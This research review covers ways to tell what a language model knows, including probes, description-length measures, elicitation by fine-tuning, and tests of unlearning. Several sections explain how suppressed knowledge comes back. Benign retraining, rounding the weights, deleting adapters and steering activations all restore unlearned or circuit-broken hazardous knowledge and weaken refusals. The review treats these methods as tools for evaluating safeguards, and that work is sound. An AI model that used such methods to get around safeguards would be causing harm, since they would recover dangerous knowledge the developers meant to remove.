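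Selectivity is better treated as a warning that a probe has room to memorise than as a measure of what the model knows, so it would be wrong to credit the model with the 26 points between 71.2 and 97.2. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag in a control task never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a control task ranked one probe as the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

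Researchers also design control tasks to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from different points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe might succeed just by recognising how far along the reasoning is. One control assigns each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than this control.

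### Charging the probe for what it learns

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with code length. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on the design of a probe and how to train it. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags without compression, at $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits each. Both of them train the probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With $K$ possible tags and batches that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

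$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ tags. Alice never sends the probe, but everything it has learned came from tags she has already paid to send. If the activations make the tags easy to predict, the probe becomes good after a few examples and the remaining tags cost little.

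Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe, a network with two hidden layers. Sending all 950,000 tags without compression would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
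| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Layer 0 represents each word before the model has taken its neighbours into account. At this layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed almost twice as many bits to learn them. Voita and Titov also found that the results measured in bits stayed consistent when they changed the size of the probe, unlike those based on accuracy.

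In the example of the 1,024 towns, if the activations contained no information about birthplaces, encoding each new person's birthplace would still take the full 10 bits, no matter how many other people the probe had trained on.

### Testing on other facts

For isolated facts, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe only on facts absent from its training. But some overlaps are easy to miss. For example, a training question about whom Anna married also reveals the answer to whom Anna's husband married. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that nobody whose spouse they asked about in training appeared as an answer in the test, and vice versa.

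Even when a probe is trained and tested on separate facts, it can learn a shortcut that works for both sets. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions with and without supporting documents and plotted its activations. The activations formed clear groups according to whether the model had received documents, but not according to whether its answer was correct.

A probe may learn another shortcut from the way researchers collect examples. If they label a model's own answers, the correct ones come mostly from questions it can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between Turku and Pori as answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this by training mostly on questions the model probably could answer. They kept questions where greedy decoding gave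 the right answer, and paired that answer with a wrong one the model produced under more random sampling.

### Hidden knowledge in three models

Their study used about 1,700 test questions that asked whom a person married, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and usually easy to mark. The models were versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and another model marked the answers. For 64 per cent of the questions, the correct answer from the dataset hadn't come up, so the researchers added it.

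Let $C$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ a method of scoring answers. The score K is the share of correct–wrong pairs that $S$ ranks properly:

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{\tilde a \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The researchers computed K with a linear probe and with three scores from the output: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

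One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
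| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Answer probability orders three of these pairs correctly, because it ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last. The probe orders all eight correctly, since it ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. K measures only this ordering. The probe gives even the correct answers probabilities below one half, so it would have rejected all six answers if it had been used to accept or reject each one.

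The probe had a higher average K than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output score's, equivalent, for example, to ranking 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every case, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

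For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2 per cent after excluding questions where the model had produced another wording of the correct answer or had given this wording a probability of 1 per cent or more.

Luck accounts for some of these cases. A random ranking would put the added answer first one time in four with three wrong candidates and one time in 51 with fifty. But the probe's training makes the result more convincing. The model produced all the correct training examples by greedy decoding and the wrong ones by unusually random sampling. If the probe had only learned to detect which answers the model was likely to write, it would have ranked an answer that never came up in 1,000 samples near the bottom.

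Recognising an answer that researchers supply is of limited use for extracting it from the model. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent only when they added the correct answer to the list. Someone who wanted Mira Holt's birthplace could use the probe to score every town on a public list, but no such list exists for dangerous recipes, for example.

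### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues think much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They gave a small Alibaba model with 0.6 billion weights a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest each contained one change of meaning, such as a misplaced "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

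A linear probe on the model's activations nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers always tested the probe on forms of argument absent from its training data.

They then looked at the model's own preference for YES over NO, which they call the margin:

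$$m = \ln \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}$$

The margin needs no probe or training, and it ranked the conclusions with a score of 0.89. It was higher for valid conclusions but above zero for all 1,200, so the model answered YES to every one. Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold for YES from zero to about 2.93, which required YES to be at least about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

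The researchers chose the threshold using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for all 30. Setting it so that half of the answers were YES worked equally well. Either way, the tester supplies one number of perhaps a dozen bits, while 1,200 answers at 81 per cent accuracy carry roughly 360 bits about which conclusions are valid, so almost all of that information comes from the model. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It left the ranking largely unchanged but centred the margins on zero, and accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent.

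When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Probe | Margin | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Ranks well | Ranks no better than guessing | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | Nothing they tested |

The small model is mostly miscalibrated. The gap between 0.89 and 0.96 is a smaller, hidden part of the problem, and it shrank to about 0.01 in related models with 4 and 8 billion weights. "Absent" in this table means that a linear probe did not find the information, though a more powerful probe might.

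Part of the probe's success had nothing to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, because some of the altered conclusions were implausible by themselves. They therefore built a second test without such clues. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether it ends at a given position. Every false position is the true end of some other path, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe without the list of moves scored exactly 0.50. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the full probe 0.58, close to the scores expected if the information were absent. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70. The maze control shows that this kind of probe doesn't find hidden answers in every case.

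Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most earlier studies tested models. They compared the probe with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was a complete sentence. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the visible features scored 0.87 and the probe 0.86. With more careful marking, the features beat the probe by 12 or 13 points for the model with 4 billion weights. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could easily see which answers were bad. Without this comparison, researchers may credit the activations with information that a reader could get from the answer itself.

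### How much of this applies to stored facts

The threshold explanation doesn't account for Gekhman and colleagues' result. K compares answers to the same question, so a model's bias toward calling every answer correct raises all the scores without changing their order. Gekhman and colleagues also tested P(True), which is very close to Villuri and colleagues' margin, and the probe still did better. The tasks also differ, since the small model was given the premises and only had to judge whether a conclusion followed, while a question about the Volvo B58 requires a fact from the weights.

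But Villuri and colleagues' other findings do raise doubts about how Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True). Gekhman and colleagues had the model answer A for correct or B for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that asking for letters can work poorly. When B stood for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the margin of the model with 4 billion weights scored as low as 0.03, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. P(True) can't have failed that badly, since it was the best of the output scores, but asking for "yes" or "no" might have worked better. Many answers also have a P(True) close to 1, where rounding can produce ties, and K counts ties as failures.

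Gekhman and colleagues also did not report how well one could rank the answers from their text alone. Their answers were short names, so they could differ less in length or completeness. But in the Volvo example, both correct answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so ranking answers by whether they repeat a word from the question would also have given a K of 1. A classifier trained on the questions and answers without the model's activations would show how much such clues contribute across the whole test.

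The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the output scores had no training. The same imbalance affects *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which requests to an AI assistant were sorted into eight classes, according to whether they needed outside information, further processing or a change to some external system. Probes on four models classified 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the requests correctly. On requests with misleading wording, they also beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 percentage points or more, so the activations clearly helped. The same models did much worse when asked to name the class themselves. But the researchers had invented the classes and their rules, including one that "find a hotel" never counts as a change, even if the user means to book. The probes could learn such rules from 1,600 labelled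 requests, while the models had only four examples. Some of the gap is therefore due to the probes learning the rules from the researchers' labels.

Training could teach Gekhman and colleagues' probe what a correct answer looks like in the activations, but not the facts their questions asked about, such as who makes the B58. They seem right to conclude that activations hold information about particular facts that three common output scores miss. The stronger claim in their definition, that no output score could match the probe, remains untested. They also worded each question only one way, and as Calderon and colleagues suggest, the model might have produced some of the missing answers in another context.

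### Information that the model uses

None of these probe results shows that a model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the information during a run and see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, read from a model's activations whether it recognises a name. They asked versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

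Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of name. One responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men". The researchers then changed the activations $x$ by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

They tried this on the version of Gemma that Google had fine-tuned for conversation, which sometimes says that it lacks the information to answer. When they added the "unknown" direction in the model with 2 billion weights, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the "known" direction, it made up details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Changing the weights so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction made refusals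 much rarer.

The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, and a push that large might disrupt a model in any direction. Ferrando and colleagues therefore added ten randomly chosen features at the same strength for comparison. The directions' effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that a model uses this information than a probe could give. Certain parts of the network normally carry facts from a person's name to the end of the question. Adding the "unknown" direction made those parts draw less on the name, which is a likely mechanism for its effect.

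Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude, in which a "can't answer" response is on by default and features for familiar names switch it off. Claude answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Claude claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

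A model like this may say "I don't know" only because a name isn't familiar enough to switch off that default, so the weights might still hold Mira Holt's birthplace. A tester could add the "known" direction and ask again, but an answer alone would prove little, because the same intervention also makes the model invent things, as in the Batkin example. The tester would need to check whether answers about many people are correct more often than guesses would be. If they are, the information comes from the weights, because the added direction is the same for every person and contains no towns.

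These experiments identify a signal about whether the model can answer and show that the model uses it, but they don't do the same for the answer itself. Nobody has shown by intervention that the information behind the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never gave when sampled affects anything else those models do, and Villuri and colleagues say their probe results are only correlations.

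### States that are not quite beliefs

People also use information that they wouldn't say they believe. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, discusses speakers who can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical but can't say how. Their minds presumably store information about the grammar of their language. In another example, men saw two photographs of the same woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched picture but generally couldn't say what was different about it. Stich uses the term "subdoxastic" for such states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

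He thinks that beliefs differ from them in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Beliefs also combine freely with one another. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If the linguist also comes to believe that the rule holds, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the linguist's mind only uses the rule to understand speech, they won't draw that conclusion from it. The stored rule affects judgements about sentences and very little else.

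The closest testable equivalent of awareness in a model is reporting, and the never-sampled answers fail that test under ordinary questioning. They might still combine with other information, which a tester could check by adapting Stich's example. The prompt might say that people born in Turku go on the red list and everyone else on the blue list, then ask which list Mira Holt belongs on. Because mentioning Turku could itself affect the answer, the tester would repeat the prompt with Pori, Oulu and other towns in its place. If the model chose the red list more readily for Turku than for the other towns, it could use the information for at least one purpose other than answering questions about birthplaces. If only a probe could tell the towns apart, the information would be closer to the stored rule of grammar.

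As an exception, Stich says we might still be willing to call a state a belief if some mechanism actively blocks the person's access to it, as psychoanalysts say of unconscious beliefs. Refusal training and the "unknown" features are plausible mechanisms of this kind. We therefore have more reason to say a model believes a fact if it outputs that fact as soon as someone disables these mechanisms than if it always fails to output it for reasons nobody has identified.

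A state can also have one of the two marks of belief without the other. A later article on the Brains blog with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The model that has learned by rote that Mira Holt was born in Turku would be in much the same position if it can name the river in Turku but not the river in her home town.

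## Altering the weights to see what was there

A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can find only information already present in the activations. A tester who has the weights can also alter them and see whether the answers change. If the model in the opening example refused to answer but named Turku after retraining on other people and other towns, it must already have held the fact. More generally, if a little training brings out far more bits of information than it supplied, the rest was already in the weights.

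### More bits than the training supplied

Suppose a model answers 10,000 four-option questions about people's birthplaces and gets 25 per cent right, no better than guessing. A tester fine-tunes it on 100 such questions about other people, and its score on the original 10,000 rises to 85 per cent.

Each training answer is one of four options, which takes at most 2 bits to record, so the 100 answers carry at most 200 bits. Someone who can only guess also needs 2 bits for each test answer. Now suppose the fine-tuned model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. The average code length of a test answer is then

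$$-0.85 \log_2 0.85 - 0.15 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

This saves 1.15 bits per question, or about 11,500 bits over the whole test. The training answers can account for at most 200 of those bits.

That limit holds even for a dishonest tester. Someone who knew all the test answers might deliberately mislabel the training questions, choosing the labels that raised the test score most. But there are only $2^{200}$ ways to label 100 four-option questions, so the choice can't convey more than 200 bits, as long as the questions and the training recipe were fixed beforehand. An honest tester, who uses the correct answers for unrelated people, supplies practically no information about the people in the test.

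### Shared rules and leaks

The other 11,300 bits need not have come from the weights, because test answers can sometimes be guessed without knowing the subject. WMDP-Bio is a public four-option test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option answers 46 per cent of its questions correctly. On 10,000 such questions, this strategy would yield about 1,500 bits, and a hundred examples might well be enough to teach it to a model that knows no biology.

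The researchers fine-tuned models on documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. False statements can't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents only prepared the models to exploit shortcuts.

The argument therefore works only if the test facts don't follow from a shared rule. Birthplaces are much safer than sums, because a model that learns to add from 100 examples can do millions of other sums. The training questions also mustn't reveal the test answers. For example, asking who else was born in Mira Holt's home town of Turku would reveal her birthplace.

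The best way to check both conditions is to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts. If that model stays near 25 per cent while the first model reaches 85, neither a shortcut nor a leak can explain the difference.

### Excess description length

Many abilities follow from rules, so researchers cannot test them with unrelated facts. Donoway and colleagues instead measure excess description length (EDL), which is how much information fine-tuning had to add to the model to produce the ability.

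The measure uses the same game between Alice and Bob as Voita and Titov's test of probes, except that the players train the model itself, starting from identical copies. Alice sends Bob the answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that they both have, and both train their copies on each answer before she encodes the next. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

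Some of what she sent is of no use for new questions. To subtract it, Donoway and colleagues compute how many bits the finished model would need for $n$ new answers of the same kind:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $P_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ answers, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average code length for an answer it hasn't trained on. Two invented cases show how the numbers can come out. Both models start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.85, but the first improves within its first 20 questions and the second improves slowly over thousands:

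| | Ability comes out quickly | Ability builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bits Alice sends | 98 | 15,000 |
| Bits the finished model would need | 85 | 8,500 |
| EDL | 13 | 6,500 |

The final abilities are equally good. Donoway and colleagues would say that fine-tuning elicited the first and taught the second.

If the answers are random, the EDL is zero on average. Alice uses 2 bits for each four-option answer throughout, and the finished model still needs 2 bits for each new one, even if repeated training has made it able to recite every answer in the training set. EDL therefore excludes isolated facts that a model has memorised, which Morris and colleagues' measure counts in full. This makes EDL useful for studying planted facts. Suppose researchers drew everybody's birthplace at random. If training on 100 people clearly improves the model's answers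 about others, the weights must already have held information about those others.

A single example can have a large effect when it selects among rules the model can already apply. Suppose a model can perform 1,000 operations on a pair of numbers, and a user's unfamiliar symbol could stand for any of them. One solved example identifies the right operation if all 1,000 would give different results. Alice needs about 10 bits to send that answer, the EDL is also about 10 bits, and the model can now solve every later problem with the same symbol. Those 10 bits only identify the operation, so whatever the model needs to perform it was already in the weights.

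Yes-or-no answers can't single out the operation as quickly. If half of the 1,000 operations give "yes", a "yes" still leaves 500 possibilities. One passage in Donoway and colleagues' paper suggests that a label can carry more information about the rule than the label's own entropy, which is impossible on average. Their formal result correctly limits an example's contribution to the number of bits in its answer or the number needed to single out the rule, whichever is smaller.

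A small EDL with a large improvement shows that the model already had an ability that solves the test, but it may not be the ability the tester had in mind. For example, learning to pick the longest option would also have a small EDL, since any language model can probably tell which of four answers is longest. The result also depends on the training recipe, and a poor one can produce a large EDL even when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues add that the model improves quickly at the start of training as it learns the expected format, so they advise scoring only the words that contain the answer.

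### How little it takes

Donoway and colleagues also describe experiments from a companion study, on models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. When fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, each additional example contributed less than the one before. When fine-tuning taught a new ability, each additional example at first contributed more. They explain this rise with a task made up of many separate parts, where the model must be trained on every part before it can do the task reliably. If there are 100 equally common parts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to cover them all.

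In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers knew what the weights held because they had put it there. They first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then trained them on a task that needed it. Learning the task now required 10 to 100 times less information and looked like elicitation.

*Bits That Count* reports the same pattern for reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example elicited much of the ability.

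Another way to limit how much training can add to a model is to limit how many weights it may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between models with no fine-tuning and fully fine-tuned versions. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95 per cent of the gap.

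A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, whatever the training data contained. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, they would hold only 200 to 340 bits, which is very little room for a new ability. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence, since 10,000 weights could hold 20,000 to 34,000 bits at the same rates, enough for a fair number of facts. In both cases, part of the gap may come from format. A model that writes a correct sentence where the test expects a single letter scores badly until it learns to write the letter, which it can do with only a few bits of new information.

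### Does unlearning remove anything?

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A company might use it to delete Mira Holt's address, or to make a model safe to publish. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, anyone who downloads the weights may be able to recover it.

In 2024 it was unclear how often unlearning left facts in a model's weights and only stopped the model from outputting them. Tests of unlearning mostly looked at outputs, which can't show whether the facts were removed or are still in the weights. Some researchers measured how much retraining it took for the knowledge to return, but without a baseline they couldn't tell whether the model was recovering the facts or learning them again.

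Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

In other words, if history had been different and the training data had contained 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is information in the weakest sense, which includes anything an observer with unlimited computing power could recover, so a practical test can show that the information is still there but cannot confirm that it is gone.

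The researchers applied each unlearning method to five groups of facts, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. If the method had only suppressed the model's output of a whole class of facts, undoing this for four groups should also undo it for the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and removed overlapping questions from WMDP. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, to check that the method had not just affected one format.

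They tested three methods, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable while training it normally on other text. Another disrupts the activations that the unwanted topics produce, and the last trains the model on wrong answers. The main result was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

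For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. Stronger unlearning did not lower it much. In one case, Deeb and Roger used unlearning so strong that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered the unlearned dates.

Bit counting alone can't support their conclusion, because the answers to the 628 retraining questions carry up to 1,256 bits and the answers to the 157 test questions carry only 314. The result also depends on the facts being independent. As a control, they invented names, gave each a random birth year, and applied the same retraining to a model that had not previously been trained on these people. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing. Some of the difference may be luck, because they kept the best of several training settings. They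 had no comparable model for the historical dates and the biology, so those results depend on how carefully they chose the questions.

The invented birthdays also gave a different result from the other facts. Deeb and Roger had fine-tuned the model on them before the unlearning, and after two of the three methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, the retrained model got fewer than 35 per cent of the birthdays right, hardly more than the model that had never seen them. Facts from fine-tuning may be stored more superficially in the weights and be easier to erase. A company that tests its deletion method on facts it has just added could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

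To test whether retraining could bring back facts that a model hides one by one, the researchers built a model that they knew would still hold the information after unlearning. They trained birthdays into the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and carried out the unlearning only in the second half. Accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 per cent.

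Deeb and Roger still warn that a failed recovery proves little. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some facts would not help recover the rest. They also mention that probes did poorly on models whose activations the second method had disrupted, so a tester who relied on probes would have concluded that the information was gone when some prompts could still get it out.

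### Unlearning since 2025

Later research mostly confirms that unlearning suppresses knowledge, and some of it shows how. The clearest evidence comes from models that recover forgotten facts after training on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that tended to recover the forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that excluded it. The bit-counting argument requires a control, a model trained from the start without that content, which ideally would gain nothing from the same fine-tuning.

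*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) directly examines the weights of networks whose concepts are logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought erased ones back. The researchers compared the directions in which the erasure and the fine-tuning had moved the weights. The two lay almost entirely along the same line, so the fine-tuning was mostly reversing the erasure. There would be no reason to expect this if the fine-tuning had been rebuilding the concept from nothing, especially with data that didn't include it.

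A similar reversal is possible without any training. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) computed a direction in the activations that corresponds to unlearning in general, using shuffled data so that the direction would not contain the deleted facts. Adding this direction while the model ran recovered part of the supposedly deleted information, and comparison directions recovered much less. The paper tentatively concludes that unlearning may be closer to suppression than to removal.

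*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one possible explanation for why further training can restore unlearned knowledge. It reports that the usual unlearning methods mainly alter the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses these changes. When the paper's own method targeted directions with less variation, less knowledge returned.

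Newer methods slow recovery, but the margin can be small. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tests a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that originally scored 64.8 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 38.9 per cent, but 25 steps of further training on 100 samples from the same field raised it to 61.0. After 100 steps, the model scored 58.4 per cent with the paper's own method and 64.5 with the standard one.

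Some of the rise from 38.9 to 61.0 per cent could have come from the 100 samples rather than from the weights. If the samples were four-option questions, their answers carried up to 200 bits. The rise corresponds to about 0.35 bits per question, or 350 bits on a test of a thousand questions. That is not far above 200, and WMDP questions can share information, so the count alone is not enough to show that the weights supplied the rest. But always choosing the longest answer scores only 46 per cent, so that shortcut can't explain the whole rise. The model also returned almost exactly to its old score, which is what we would expect if the knowledge had been suppressed.

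### Rounding the weights and removing parts

Knowledge can also return after a change that involves no examples, such as rounding the model's weights, which people often do to save memory. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and someone rounds them to 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.125 apart. An unlearning method that tries to preserve the rest of the model may move each weight only slightly, say by 0.002. A change that small makes a weight round to a different value only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

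Rounding does not guarantee that the knowledge returns. The few weights that do round differently now differ by a whole step, so some of the unlearning may survive. Rounding to 4 bits per weight also damages what a model has stored, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. But when a deleted fact does come back, that is very strong evidence that it was still in the weights, because the instruction "round every weight to the nearest of 16 values" takes very few bits and contains no facts about anyone.

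Removing the part of a network that suppresses information can have the same effect. In the simplest case, the safeguard is an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier. If the adapter is a separate file, deleting it restores the original model exactly. The suppression may also depend on something inside the main network, such as the "unknown" direction that Ferrando and colleagues blocked in Gemma to make refusals rarer.

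Unlike rounding, removal requires the tester to choose which parts to remove, and the tester has to account for the information that choice can add. There are about $2^{138}$ ways to remove 20 parts out of 1,000. If the tester tries many of them and keeps the one that makes the model output the right answers, the choice may have supplied up to 138 bits, which is more than enough to specify a telephone number. If the tester instead chooses the parts using facts about other people, and only then asks about Mira Holt, the choice supplies no information about her.

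### Models that never had the information

The same training should affect a model that suppresses knowledge differently from one that lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the biology that WMDP-Bio covers. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of these documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

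The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on a version of the biology test in which a model scores each answer without seeing the others. Their outputs looked much like those of models that had learned the biology and then received a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on unwanted topics.

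The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to the biology in question. The circuit-broken models soon recovered their knowledge of the biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since both kinds were trained on the same articles, the articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models the biology, and the knowledge they recovered must already have been in their weights.

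The researchers then trained the models on text about the missing subject. Other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Because the text contains much of what the filter had removed, this tests how much training it takes to teach the models that knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it piece by piece, unlike one that is only suppressing it.

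The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still answer questions by using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. This limits the protection that filtering offers, because a user may be able to supply the text.

These models are small by current standards, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so the filter had limited knowledge to keep out. Some traces of the biology may have got past the filter, but the results show that whatever remained was too little for extensive training to bring out.

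### A skill that survived filtering

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried filtering on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts, and compared how many real software flaws each could exploit:

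| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The additional training raised the score by 57 points with the security material and by 48 without it, so more than four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on that material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found that the released model was as capable in simulated attacks as one of the strongest closed models of June 2026.

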